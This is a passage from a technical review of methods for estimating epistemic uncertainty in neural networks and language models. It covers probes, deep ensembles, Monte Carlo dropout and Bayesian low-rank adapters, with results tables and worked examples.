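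This argument depends on the uncertain claim that language models behave like Bayesians. Wang and Holmes cite experiments by Falck and colleagues (2024) that supported the claim on artificial numerical data when few examples were generated. Even a model that passes this check may start from a poor prior. The model that moves its probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.8 after one head, and to 0.2 after one tail, is consistent with Bayesian reasoning about a biased coin. The measure gives it a reducible loss of 0.3 even if every coin is fair.

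Wang and Holmes call the uncertainty subjective for this reason, and also assess whether a model's expected losses match its actual losses. They found the measure promising for deciding which questions warrant collecting more real examples.

### Predicting where a larger model would be confident

Ahdritz and colleagues obtained much better results from the internal states of language models than from their copying test. A model that is uncertain about the next word after "Vänern is the largest lake in" lacks knowledge, but it can be uncertain after "Vänern is" because many continuations fit. To label such cases in ordinary text, they used a larger model as a substitute for the true distribution. They labelled the small model's uncertainty epistemic if the larger model was confident about the token, and aleatoric if the larger model was unsure too.

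They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict these labels from the small model's activations alone. The training text came from Wikipedia articles newer than the LLaMA models' training data, so the larger model could not have memorised them. In the main experiment, the small model's entropy was always between 2 and 3 bits, while the larger model's was either near zero or in the same range. The two labels were equally common, and each preceding token appeared equally often with both, which ruled out some easy shortcuts.

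| Small and larger model | Entropy threshold | Linear probe, Wikipedia | Code | European Parliament | Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B and 30B | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA 7B and 65B | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Pythia 1.4B and 12B | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

The values are AUROCs, and the probes were trained only on Wikipedia. Within this narrow range, the small model's own entropy barely predicts the label, but its activations predict the label well. The probes also work on other kinds of text, although the Pythia probe loses much of its advantage on code. These results strengthen the evidence from *Inside-Out* that a network's internal states contain information missing from its answers.

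Part of the high score comes from leaving out intermediate cases. When the task included every token, labelled by whether the larger model's entropy was above or below 1 bit, accuracy for LLaMA 7B and 65B fell from about 85 to about 75 per cent. The labels are also far from equally common in real text, so a practical detector would be less reliable than the balanced tests suggest.

The labels depend on the assumption that the larger model's uncertainty is aleatoric. If neither model has learned an obscure date, the method labels the small model's uncertainty about it as aleatoric, although a reference book would resolve it. A larger model that had learned more facts would change some of those labels to epistemic, even if the small model and the question stayed the same. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The probes therefore predict which uncertainty a particular larger model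 would resolve. They do so only for tokens on which the small model is already uncertain, so the test excludes confident errors.

Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, avoid the need for a larger model by comparing a network with an imaginary version of itself that has received a perfect prompt. They use the same definition of epistemic uncertainty as Tomov and colleagues, the distance from the truth, and let the perfectly prompted model stand in for p*. Both versions have the same weights, so their predictions can differ only through their final internal states, h and h*. The divergence is at most

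2 × ‖W‖ × ‖h* − h‖

where W is the fixed matrix that turns internal states into token scores.

Nobody can find the perfect prompt, so h* is unknown. For questions about a supplied passage, Bakman and colleagues assume that three features account for most of the difference: whether the model relies on the passage, whether it understands it, and whether it answers honestly. They use a small number of labelled examples to find a direction in the activations for each feature, then combine the three readings into one score, which requires no sampling. The score beat methods that use no labelled examples, including sampling, by up to 16 points on the prediction-rejection ratio, a measure like the one Goloburda and colleagues used but with a maximum of 100. It beat other methods trained on labelled examples by up to 13 points.

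The inequality does not determine which features matter, so the experiments support the choice of features more than the theory. The perfectly prompted model is a plausible substitute for the truth when the answer is in the passage. For a fact missing from the training data, the perfect prompt would have to contain the fact itself.

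## Deep ensembles

Pair training and probes are meant to extract a measure of ignorance from one network. A deep ensemble is a more direct method, in which the analyst trains several copies of the same network separately and checks where their predictions differ. Every member should learn the same answer to a question if the training data determine it, but members may learn different answers if the data don't.

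Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, introduced the method as a way to measure uncertainty:

1. Choose one network design and give each of M copies its own random starting weights.
2. Train each copy separately on the whole data set, with the examples in a different random order.
3. Average the members' predicted probabilities, counting every member equally.
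4. Read the differences between the members' predictions as uncertainty about the model.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend five members. All members share the same design, data and training procedure, and differ only in their starting weights and the order of the examples. Statisticians often train each member on a random resample of the data instead, but a resample contains only about 63 per cent of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling made their networks worse. Because their members are all trained on the same data, disagreement between them does not show what the network would have learned from a different sample.

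Their disagreement score is the sum of the Kullback-Leibler divergences from each member's prediction to the average prediction, so it equals M times the mutual information. In the earlier example, where five models had 0.51 bits of mutual information, the score would be about 2.6 bits. Scores from ensembles of different sizes are therefore comparable only after dividing by M.

On ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 categories, averaging the predictions of five networks reduced the error rate from a single network's 22.2 per cent to 19.1 per cent, and the average negative log probability of the correct label from 1.38 to 1.17 bits. Adding five more networks reduced these figures only to 18.7 per cent and 1.14 bits. In another test, networks trained on handwritten digits classified pictures of letters. The entropy of their average prediction increased with the number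 of networks, as it should. But the networks agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

### Why different starts lead to different predictions

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps that reduce the network's loss. Many settings of the weights give a low loss, and training from different starting weights leads to different settings.

Different weights don't guarantee different predictions, because swapping two internal units along with their connections changes the weights but not the output. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, therefore compared predictions directly, mostly with small image classifiers. Networks trained from different starting weights reached similar accuracy but often disagreed about individual images. Snapshots from a single training run and random variations around one trained network gave much more similar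 predictions, even when their weights were far apart.

They also gave photographs of house numbers to classifiers trained to recognize animals and vehicles, so none of the available classes was correct. The divergence among five predictions was 0.384 for separately trained networks, 0.153 for snapshots from one training run, and only 0.034 for the simplest kind of random variation around a finished network.

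Researchers have found curved paths between trained networks along which the loss stays low, although a straight line between two networks crosses a region of high loss. Fort and colleagues observed that predictions change along these curved paths while accuracy hardly changes. Good performance on the training data therefore does not determine what a network will predict elsewhere.

The starting weights contributed more to these differences than the data order did. On graphics processors, even runs with the same starting weights and data order ended with slightly different predictions.

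### How closely an ensemble approximates a posterior

Each trained member is roughly at a peak of the posterior over weights, since it fits the data about as well as any network with similar weights. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) credits Wilson and Izmailov (2020) with the view that a deep ensemble approximates Bayesian averaging over several such peaks. Many Bayesian methods that need less compute explore only one peak.

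An ensemble approximates the true posterior only crudely, because it weights every member equally instead of weighting each region by its probability, and it leaves out the plausible networks around each member. The review describes a variant by Pearce and colleagues (2020) that pulls each member towards its own random draw from the prior, which brings the ensemble closer to a posterior. It also cites work by Wild and colleagues (2023) that makes a more rigorous link to Bayesian inference, but concludes that ordinary ensembles lack the formal justification of traditional Bayesian methods.

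Lakshminarayanan and colleagues call their method non-Bayesian and see some advantage in that. Bayesian averaging assumes that one of the candidate models is right and concentrates its weight on the best one as data accumulate. Combining models can work better when none of them is right.

*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) points out that mutual information is a Bayesian quantity because it requires the weights to be random. In a deep ensemble, the randomness comes from the starting weights and the order of the data, and nobody has chosen it to represent a reasonable prior belief. Strictly speaking, then, the mutual information measures how much a prediction depends on the starting weights and data order.

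### Why M members cannot show more than log M

The number of members limits how much disagreement an ensemble can show. Each member contributes a share of 1/M to the average forecast p̄, so p̄(y) is at least pₘ(y)/M for every answer y and every member m. It follows that

log₂ [pₘ(y)/p̄(y)] ≤ log₂ M

Mutual information is an average of the left-hand side over members and answers, so it cannot exceed log₂ M either. It reaches this limit only when no two members give any probability to the same answer. The limit is 1 bit for two members, 1.58 bits for three, 2.32 for five and 3.32 for ten.

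Suppose the training data contain no information about an obscure poet's birthday, and each network becomes certain of a random date. Over all plausible networks, the mutual information is about 8.5 bits. An ensemble of three networks can show at most 1.58 bits, the same as if only three dates were possible. A small ensemble can therefore reveal that the date is unknown, but not how many dates are plausible.

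Small ensembles underestimate disagreement on average even when the limit is not the problem. If half of all plausible networks are certain of "yes" and half of "no", the full mutual information is 1 bit. Three random members all agree a quarter of the time, giving an estimate of zero, and otherwise split two to one, giving 0.92 bits, so the average estimate is 0.69 bits. Five members all agree one time in sixteen, and their average estimate is 0.83 bits. Unanimity among three networks is therefore weak evidence that the data settle a yes-or-no question.

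### From single labels to whole answers

An image classifier outputs one list of probabilities, which is easy to average. A language model assigns a probability to every possible sequence of tokens. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are more than 10⁸⁹ sequences of length 20, so nobody can compute the mutual information by summing over all of them.

*Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (Malinin and Gales, 2020) describes how to estimate the mutual information from samples. One member generates an answer, and every member computes the probability of that answer. The logarithm of the ratio of the first member's probability to the average across all members gives one estimate. Averaging these estimates over many answers from all the members is more accurate, but all M networks must process every answer.

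There are two ways to combine the members' probabilities, and they give different results. In the formulas below, E is the average over members:

whole-answer average: E[p(y₁) × p(y₂|y₁) × …]

token-by-token average: E[p(y₁)] × E[p(y₂|y₁)] × …

Suppose one member gives "New" a probability of 0.9 as the first token, and then gives "York" 0.9, while another member gives each 0.1. The whole-answer average for "New York" is (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41, while the token-by-token average is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Whole-answer averaging assumes that a single member generated the whole answer. After "New", it therefore gives the first member nine times the weight of the second, because the first gave "New" nine times the probability. Token-by-token averaging weights both members equally at every step.

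Only the whole-answer average matches the mutual information between an answer and the network that produced it. That information is at most log M, however long the answer is. Token-by-token disagreements can add up to more than log M over a long answer, because the members start with equal weights again at each token.

Malinin and Gales also propose *reverse* mutual information, which is the divergence from the ensemble's average forecast to each member's forecast, averaged over the members. It grows without bound as a member's probability for an answer that the others favour approaches zero. It also takes less computation, since it uses the answers that the combined model generates anyway.

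### Translation models that copied their input

Malinin and Gales trained ten translation networks for each of two language pairs, and six speech-recognition networks, varying only the random start. Averaging the networks' predictions token by token produced slightly better output than averaging them over whole answers. On clean speech, for example, the word error rate was 4.2 per cent with token-by-token averaging, 4.5 per cent with whole-answer averaging and 5.6 per cent with a single network.

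They then tested whether the English-to-German ensemble could identify unusual input. The table shows the AUROC, which here is the chance that an unusual sentence scores higher than an ordinary sentence of written English. The ensemble averages its members' forecasts token by token, except where the heading indicates otherwise.

| Unusual input | Total uncertainty | Mutual information | Mutual information, whole-answer average | Reverse mutual information |
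|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of spoken English | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| English with the words shuffled | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| French | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| German | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.89 |

When the networks received French or German, they tended to copy it into the output with high confidence. Total uncertainty, the spread of their combined forecast, was therefore lower for these sentences than for the English ones they could translate. Repeated samples would also have varied little. But the networks still differed in the probability they assigned to the copied text, so measures of their disagreement revealed the error that total uncertainty missed.

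Mutual information did much worse with the whole-answer average, although that average is the theoretically consistent one. This is probably because that average gives more and more weight to the members that found the earlier tokens probable, so disagreement over later tokens has little effect.

Disagreement was less useful for finding mistakes in ordinary sentences. On the prediction-rejection ratio, where 100 is a perfect ranking, the best total-uncertainty score reached 45.8 for German translations and the best disagreement score 28.9. On clean speech, the figures were 65.9 and 61.0. A gap is expected, because an ambiguous sentence can cause a mistake even when all the members agree. Part of the gap also exists because the best total-uncertainty score uses the probability of the words in the output. A score based on the entropy over all possible next words reached 28.1 for German, about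 the same as disagreement.

The earlier image-captioning study by Xiao and Wang points the other way, since disagreement correlated somewhat better with invented objects than the members' own entropy did. They also used it to change what the captioning model wrote. The program that builds a caption keeps several candidates and normally prefers the most probable ones. Xiao and Wang subtracted a penalty for uncertainty from each candidate's score:

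score = log p(y|x) − λ × uncertainty

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This reduced invented content at some cost in standard measures of caption quality, and penalising disagreement gave a better trade-off than penalising the members' average entropy or the total.

### Corrupted images and unfamiliar data

The largest comparison of ensembles with other methods tested them under distribution shift, where inputs differ from the training data. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five strengths to images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it was right. The table gives the median over all 80 combinations of corruption and strength.

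| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.102 |
| Single network with temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.072 |
| Ten-member ensemble | 0.037 | 0.032 |

Temperature scaling adjusts a network's confidence to match its accuracy on a separate set of ordinary images. It worked well for mild corruption but much less well for severe corruption, because an adjustment fitted to ordinary images doesn't suit badly distorted ones. The ensemble's calibration also worsened as corruption increased, but more slowly. Most of the benefit came from the first five members, although adding more, up to 50, helped a little.

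Ovadia and colleagues found a similar pattern in text. They trained a small network to sort messages into ten topics, then gave it messages on ten other topics. Only the ensemble had consistently higher entropy on the unfamiliar topics.

In predicting clicks on advertisements, however, the ensemble's median calibration error was slightly higher than a single network's (0.100 compared with 0.097), although it did better on some other measures. In a test with DNA from both familiar and unfamiliar bacteria, the ensemble was the best method, but fewer than 65 per cent of its predictions with at least 90 per cent confidence were right.

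All these results describe the average forecast. They show that averaging several networks gives more reliable probabilities on unfamiliar data, but they do not test whether mutual information correctly divides the uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. The networks were also far smaller than current language models, and each learned a single task.

### Agreement on a wrong answer

Ensemble members with the same design and data can all make the same mistake. Johnson and colleagues showed this with a large set of yes-or-no outcomes whose true probability varied slowly in some places and rapidly in others. Where it varied rapidly, the members couldn't fit the changes and all learned nearly the same wrong curve, so the ensemble's estimated uncertainty was low there despite its large error.

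A simplified example shows why more members would not help. Suppose the true probability alternates between 0.9 and 0.1 over distances too short for the network to represent. The network's best possible forecast is 0.5, and with enough data every member learns it. The mutual information is then zero, although each forecast is off by 0.4. More data or more members would only increase the agreement, while a more flexible network could remove the error. Johnson and colleagues warn that even the largest models probably underfit in this way for some inputs.

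*Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) states that mutual information is a meaningful measure of epistemic uncertainty only if the assumed prior and model are well specified. False statements in the training data cause a similar problem. If most documents repeat the same wrong date, networks trained on them will probably all learn it, whatever their starting weights.

Mutual information can also miss ignorance that all the networks share. Suppose five networks have learned nothing about a four-option question and each gives every option a probability of 0.25. The mutual information is zero and the members' average entropy is 2 bits, so the usual decomposition classes all of their ignorance as aleatoric. Wimmer and colleagues suggest that mutual information is better at measuring conflict than ignorance. This is a particular problem for well-calibrated language models,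 because their forecasts spread out when they are ignorant, which leaves less disagreement between the members of an ensemble.

### Whether larger networks disagree less

*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) raises the possibility that disagreement between ensemble members disappears as models grow, which it calls epistemic uncertainty collapse. The proposed explanation is that a large network may already behave like an ensemble of smaller ones, so most of the disagreement is averaged out inside each member before the members are compared.

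For example, suppose small networks are certain of either "yes" or "no", with equal probability, and a large network behaves like the average of 100 of them. Its forecast will usually lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The paper gives an approximation for mutual information based on variances:

½ log₂ (1 + variance between members / average variance within members)

The variance between the large networks is 0.25/100 = 0.0025, and the average variance within them is 0.2475. The mutual information is therefore about 0.007 bits, compared with 1 bit for an ensemble of the small networks. The average forecast is still 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit. The ignorance is unchanged, but nearly all of it now counts as aleatoric under the usual decomposition.

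How far this happens in practice depends on whether large networks behave like averages of many independent parts. If the parts share most of their errors, averaging them removes much less of the disagreement. The calculation also shows that a fall in mutual information from a small model to a large one does not prove that the large model's forecasts are more accurate. Checking that requires comparing the forecasts with correct answers.

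### One larger network or several smaller ones

Deep ensembles use more parameters than a single network, which may explain some of their success. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) questions whether a single larger network could do just as well. Ovadia and colleagues tested a simple version of this objection by doubling the number of filters in their CIFAR-10 networks. The wider networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated under medium to strong corruption. But they only doubled the width of one design, so a much larger or better designed network might still match the ensemble.

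The objection could be decisive for someone who only wants a better forecast, but it matters less for measuring epistemic uncertainty, because a larger network still gives only one predictive distribution per prompt.

Cost is the more serious obstacle for language models. Training and running M networks each take M times the computing power needed for one, and running them also takes M times the memory. A model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per weight, so five need about 700. The members can train in parallel, which shortens training but doesn't reduce its cost.

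A developer with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between one large model and several smaller ones. Each smaller model would know less, and their disagreement would partly reflect gaps that the large model doesn't have, so it would not directly measure the large model's uncertainty. The three-model ensemble that Tomov and colleagues used avoided the cost of pretraining, but its models disagreed for reasons beyond their different random starts.

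Another way to save money is to estimate the disagreement from one network. Grünefeld and colleagues do this for models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. They calculate how strongly the probability of an answer would respond to small changes in every weight, and use the squared size of that response as an estimate of the variance between plausible models:

variance of p(y) ≈ ‖∇p(y)‖²

where ∇p(y) lists the rate at which p(y) changes with each weight. This needs no second model, but it covers only networks very close to the one at hand. In the experiments by Fort and colleagues, such neighbours made similar predictions, and most of the disagreement was between networks that had started from different places.

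## Monte Carlo dropout

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one training run, whereas a deep ensemble needs several. This is because it makes different versions of a single network by randomly switching off some of the network's internal units before each prediction.

Dropout began as a training technique against overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. For each example, the training program sets each unit's output to zero with a probability called the dropout rate. The resulting pattern of kept and dropped units is called a mask. Because any unit may be missing, the network learns not to depend on particular combinations of units. After training, engineers normally switch dropout off and scale the weights down to keep signals about as strong as their average during training.

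Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on:

1. Draw a random mask for every layer.
2. Run the input through the masked network and record the prediction.
3. Repeat with new masks.
4. Average the predictions, and treat the differences between them as uncertainty about the model.

Gal and Ghahramani tried Monte Carlo dropout on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide in the air at Mauna Loa in Hawaii. Far beyond the last training date, the network with dropout switched off confidently predicted an absurd value. With dropout on, the prediction was still absurd, but predictions from the masked versions of the network varied widely. The spread depended on the network's design. With a different activation function, Gal and Ghahramani had to plot eight standard deviations instead of two to make it visible.

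### Masks as draws from a posterior

Dropping a unit has the same effect as setting all its outgoing weights to zero. Each mask therefore corresponds to one setting of the weights, and random masks give a probability distribution q over these settings. Gal and Ghahramani argue that q approximates the posterior over weights.

Their argument uses variational inference, which replaces a posterior that nobody can compute with the closest member of a simpler family. To find it, the training program minimizes

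−E[log p(data|w)] + KL(q||prior)

where E is the average over weights w drawn from q. The average is the loss on the training data under random masks, which dropout training reduces anyway. The divergence from the prior is approximately a penalty on large weights, which many training programs also include. If this is right, ordinary dropout training already fits q, and each mask at prediction time is a draw from an approximate posterior.

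The derivation assumes dropout before every layer of weights and a normal prior. It also ties the strength of the weight penalty, λ, to other quantities:

λ = p l²/(2Nτ)

Here p is the probability of keeping a unit, l is a setting of the prior, N is the number of training examples and τ is the precision of the data (1 divided by the variance of the noise). Doubling the training data without changing the penalty in effect changes the prior or the assumed noise. A network trained without dropout has never fitted q, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

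### One mask for each answer

Sampling tokens draws every answer from one predictive distribution, p, because the weights stay fixed. Monte Carlo dropout samples masks that change the weights, so each mask has its own predictive distribution, and mutual information can measure how much these distributions differ. Drawing another mask takes far less compute than training another ensemble member.

However, the analyst needs either several answers from each mask or the probabilities that each masked network computes. One answer per mask is not enough, just as tossing each coin once cannot distinguish fair coins from coins with two identical faces.

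Gal, Hron and Kendall treat one set of masked weights as one draw of a function in *Concrete Dropout* (2017). A language model applies its function for each token, so the mask must stay the same throughout an answer for the whole answer to come from one model. Dropout software normally draws new masks on every pass through the network, which would mean a new model for every token.

For example, half the masks might make a model certain that a poet was born on 3 May, and the other half that the date was 9 June. If the program keeps one mask for the whole answer, each date appears half the time. Suppose it instead draws a new mask between the day and the month, and each masked network gives its own month whatever the day. Then 3 May, 3 June, 9 May and 9 June each appear a quarter of the time, so the entropy rises from 1 bit to 2, and half the answers are dates that no single masked network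 would give. All the answers also now come from one blended distribution, so repeated answers can no longer show that the masks disagree.

### A spread that more data does not reduce

Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as a model sees more relevant data, but the dropout rate is usually fixed before training. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) proves that copying every training example any number of times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged, because training minimizes an average loss and the copies don't change the average. Osband and colleagues call the result somewhat contrived. It also assumes a fixed weight penalty, whereas Gal and Ghahramani's formula lowers the penalty as the number of training examples grows, though the dropout rate stays the same even then.

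A single linear unit shows the problem. Suppose the unit's average output after training is 2 and the probability of keeping it is 0.9. To preserve the average, the program divides the output of a kept unit by 0.9. The output is then 2.22 nine times in ten and zero otherwise, and its variance is

2² × 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.44

This variance is the same whether the unit learned its weight from ten examples or a million. By contrast, a Bayesian who starts with a standard normal prior and estimates the output from n measurements, each with a noise variance of 1, has a posterior variance of 1/(n + 1), which is about 0.09 after ten measurements and 0.000001 after a million.

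The variance depends on the size of the network. If 100 units each contribute 0.02 to the same output of 2, and the program drops them independently, the variance falls to 0.0044. A trained network can have a lower variance because many units contribute to its output, but this reduction comes from the layout of the network and doesn't measure how much evidence it was trained on.

### Choosing or learning the rate

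Researchers can choose the dropout rate by testing several values on held-out data. *Concrete Dropout* describes searches that pick the rate giving held-out data the highest probability, so the rate can be lower when there is more training data. Each search requires training many networks, which takes a lot of computation for large models and is impractical when new data keep arriving. Researchers also sometimes tune the rate for accuracy, which need not produce the right amount of disagreement. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026), for example, reports choosing a rate of 12.5 per cent because it gave the highest accuracy.

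The method in *Concrete Dropout* learns a dropout rate for each layer during training. It replaces the on-off masks with values that vary smoothly between 0 and 1, so that training can adjust the rate in small steps, as it does the weights. The prior pushes the rate towards 0.5, more strongly in larger networks, while the data push it towards zero, more strongly as the number of examples grows.

Gal and colleagues tested this in *Concrete Dropout* on noisy points around a straight line. With 10 points, the learned dropout rates were near 0.5 in every layer. With 10,000 points, they were between 0.2 and 0.4, and the predictions were less spread out. On images of handwritten digits, the rates in the first two layers fell to zero as the training set grew, but those in the later layers changed relatively little. Most of the rates also rose with the size of the network, so two networks trained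 on the same data can give different estimates of epistemic uncertainty because one is wider.

*Deep Insights*, a chapter of Yarin Gal's doctoral thesis, proves that in linear regression the best dropout rate goes to zero as the data grow without limit. In deeper networks, the variational objective was better with a rate of 0.5 than with no dropout at one assumed noise level, although 0.5 gave worse predictions on test data. At two lower noise levels, the objective was a good guide to test performance, and using a thousand times as much data also fixed the mismatch at the first level. Osband and colleagues accept that learned dropout rates improve the approximation in the long run, but point out that nobody has shown how quickly this happens or how large the remaining error is.

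*Rate-In* (2024) instead adjusts the dropout rates at prediction time, according to how much information each layer is allowed to lose. The final rates do not depend on the starting rates, and in tests on artificial data the uncertainty intervals were narrower and more stable than with a constant rate. However, someone still has to choose how much information loss to allow.

Learning the dropout rates addresses the objection about the total amount of data better than the related objection about where the data lie, because each layer applies its learned rate to every input. If a training set has a million examples about one subject and none about another, the network uses the same rates for both, and the spread of sampled predictions can differ only because of how the masks interact with each input.

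### Gaps in the training data

In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) tested whether the spread grows where data are missing. They fitted curves to 15, 50 or 150 points, with a gap in the middle of the range. They compared a network with a 15 per cent dropout rate to two Bayesian methods that are practical only for small problems: a Gaussian process, which assigns probabilities directly to curves, and a small network whose weights they sampled from its posterior.

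Both Bayesian methods became less certain in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, while the dropout network's spread was nearly constant across the whole range. Similarly, on a two-dimensional surface with a hole in the data, the dropout network made large errors inside the hole but showed no more uncertainty there than elsewhere.

When Djupskås and colleagues combined dropout networks with different random starts, the spread did grow in the gap. It matched the Bayesian methods even more closely when they trained those networks without dropout. The useful disagreement therefore came from the different starts, which fits Fort and colleagues' earlier finding that variations around one trained network make similar predictions.

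This seems to contradict the carbon dioxide test, in which the spread grew far from the data. The networks in that test had four or five layers of 1,024 units, while the curve-fitting networks had two layers of 32. *Deep Insights* reports that larger networks seem to give better uncertainty estimates, which may explain part of the difference. Djupskås and colleagues say that rejecting the method entirely would take more experiments, but advise against reading its spread as epistemic uncertainty without checking.

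### Whether the method is Bayesian

A more basic objection is that masks do not approximate the posterior at all. In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) point out that a network has only a finite number of masks, so q gives zero probability to any setting of the weights that no mask produces. They fitted a model with ten weights to data from a known curve. The masks produced 1,024 curves, none of them the true one. Because q excluded all other settings of the weights, the divergence from the exact posterior to q was infinite, while approximations that used normal distributions had divergences between 0.8 and 4.2.

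This test is harsh, because a deep ensemble of five networks would also fail it, and a finite set of models can still make good predictions. The positions of the 1,024 curves are a more serious problem. Training fits only one set of weights, and every other set comes from setting some of those weights to zero. The distribution over weights therefore has many separate peaks even when the true posterior has only one.

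Le Folgoc and colleagues suggest interpreting dropout instead as adding a prior belief that many weights are exactly zero. Under this interpretation, the program finds a single best estimate of the weights and draws the masks from the prior, so the disagreement between masks partly reflects an assumption made before seeing any data. *Deep Insights* gives this some support. It finds that such a prior leads, approximately, to a distribution much like dropout's, and it considers the possibility that the dropout rate is part of the model rather than of the approximation.

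Dropout can still make good forecasts. *On the Importance of Strong Baselines* (2018) repeated regression experiments from papers that had claimed to outperform dropout. When dropout networks were trained under the same conditions as their rivals, they did better than three Bayesian methods that were more elaborate and came a close second to a fourth. These experiments tested the quality of the predictions, and a method can predict well without measuring epistemic uncertainty correctly.

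### Dropout in language models

Developers may pretrain a language model without dropout because overfitting is less of a concern when training passes over a huge text collection only once or a few times. Turning dropout on afterwards removes units that were always present during training. The model's answers may then vary because the network is damaged, whether or not it has learned the fact in question.

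In *Uncertainty-aware Language Modeling for Selective Question Answering*, Yang, Ravikumar and colleagues (2023) tested two language models with software from their company, Themis AI. Following Gal and Ghahramani's variational argument, they made several random passes through each model and used the spread of the results to decide which answers to keep. BERT, an older model with 108 million weights, had to find answers in short passages, and they converted it before fine-tuning it on about 130,000 questions. They converted Llama 2-Chat 7B, which writes its own answers, without further training, so the variational argument covers it only if its developer had trained it with matching dropout. The table gives the percentage of kept answers that were correct.

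| Share of answers kept | BERT, by probability | BERT, by spread | Llama 2-Chat, by probability | Llama 2-Chat, by spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 70.6 | 72.4 | 57.2 | 57.2 |
| Half | 76.4 | 83.9 | 61.2 | 67.1 |
| 10 per cent | 64.9 | 91.6 | 53.7 | 79.7 |
| 1 per cent | 3.3 | 95.0 | 38.5 | 100 |

For BERT, random passes did about as well as an ensemble and took 1.2 times as long as a single prediction, compared with 5 times for the ensemble. But the results for plain probability look suspicious, because its most confident answers were only 3.3 per cent accurate, far worse than probabilities usually achieve. BERT had learned to reply that a passage contains no answer, which was always wrong on this test because every question was answerable. Many of its most confident replies may have been of this kind, so the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of the random passes.

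Yang and colleagues conclude that repeating a question until the model is highly confident eliminates hallucinations. The perfect score suggesting this covers only 1 per cent of Llama's answers, and the published percentages are consistent with as few as 13 answers. The software also measures uncertainty separately for each token rather than comparing whole answers from fixed dropout masks.

### Dropout inside low-rank adapters

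Recent studies more often use dropout as a baseline when they fine-tune a large model through a low-rank adapter, a small trainable addition to its frozen weights. In *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama 3.1 8B on six sets of common-sense and science questions. They then tested models fine-tuned on one of these sets with similar questions and with college chemistry and physics questions. The table gives the calibration error in percentage points, averaged over the sets in each column.

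| Method | Six original sets | Similar questions | College chemistry and physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 12.1 | 12.6 | 35.4 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 11.2 | 11.5 | 32.0 |
| Learned masks | 4.1 | 5.0 | 15.0 |

Dropout lowered calibration error on all ten tests, but usually only slightly, and hardly changed accuracy. An ensemble of adapters had lower calibration error than dropout on every test.

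Zhang and colleagues produce the learned masks by treating an adapter as a sum of eight simple components and learning how often to switch each one off. To check whether the learning matters, they also switched off a fixed number of components at random. Even the best fixed number did worse than the learned masks, and the best number depended on the task. Switching off many components badly reduced accuracy on two sets of questions but slightly improved it on another. This supports the objection to fixed rates, although the evidence comes from the designers of the competing method.

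Averaging over ten masks also made evaluation six to eight times slower than with an ordinary adapter. The learned masks change only the adapter, so every draw has the same pretrained weights. If Llama learned a wrong date in pretraining and the fine-tuning data never mention it, the masked versions will probably all repeat the error.

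## Bayesian low-rank adapters

The learned masks that Zhang and colleagues tested belong to a family of methods that keep a pretrained model's weights fixed and put a probability distribution over a small adapter. These methods require far less compute than training several large models, and their designers report large improvements in calibration. Researchers have done much less to test whether disagreement between the sampled adapters measures epistemic uncertainty.

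### Why an adapter makes a posterior affordable

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues published in 2022, freezes each pretrained weight matrix W₀ and learns a small correction to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

A has r rows and B has r columns, where r is the rank, and α is a fixed scaling factor. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, an adapter of rank 8 uses A to compress the inputs into eight numbers and B to turn them into a change in the outputs. Together, A and B have 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in W₀. B usually starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly like the pretrained one when fine-tuning begins. Adding the correction to W₀ after training lets the adapted model run as fast as the original.

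A Gaussian posterior needs a covariance for every pair of weights. For W₀ that would be about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ numbers, or more than a petabyte at four bytes each. For the adapter it is 4.3 billion numbers, or about 17 gigabytes. This is still too much for a model with dozens of adapted matrices, so all the methods below simplify the posterior further.

Most of these methods make a forecast by drawing several adapters from the posterior, running the model with each and averaging the probabilities. Every draw has the same W₀, so the draws can differ only in what the fine-tuning data did not determine.

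### Laplace-LoRA

Adam Yang and colleagues introduced Laplace-LoRA in 2024. It starts from an ordinary adapter and estimates how far the weights could move before they fit the data noticeably worse. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, describe the procedure, which has these steps:

1. Fine-tune an adapter in the usual way to get weights θ̂.
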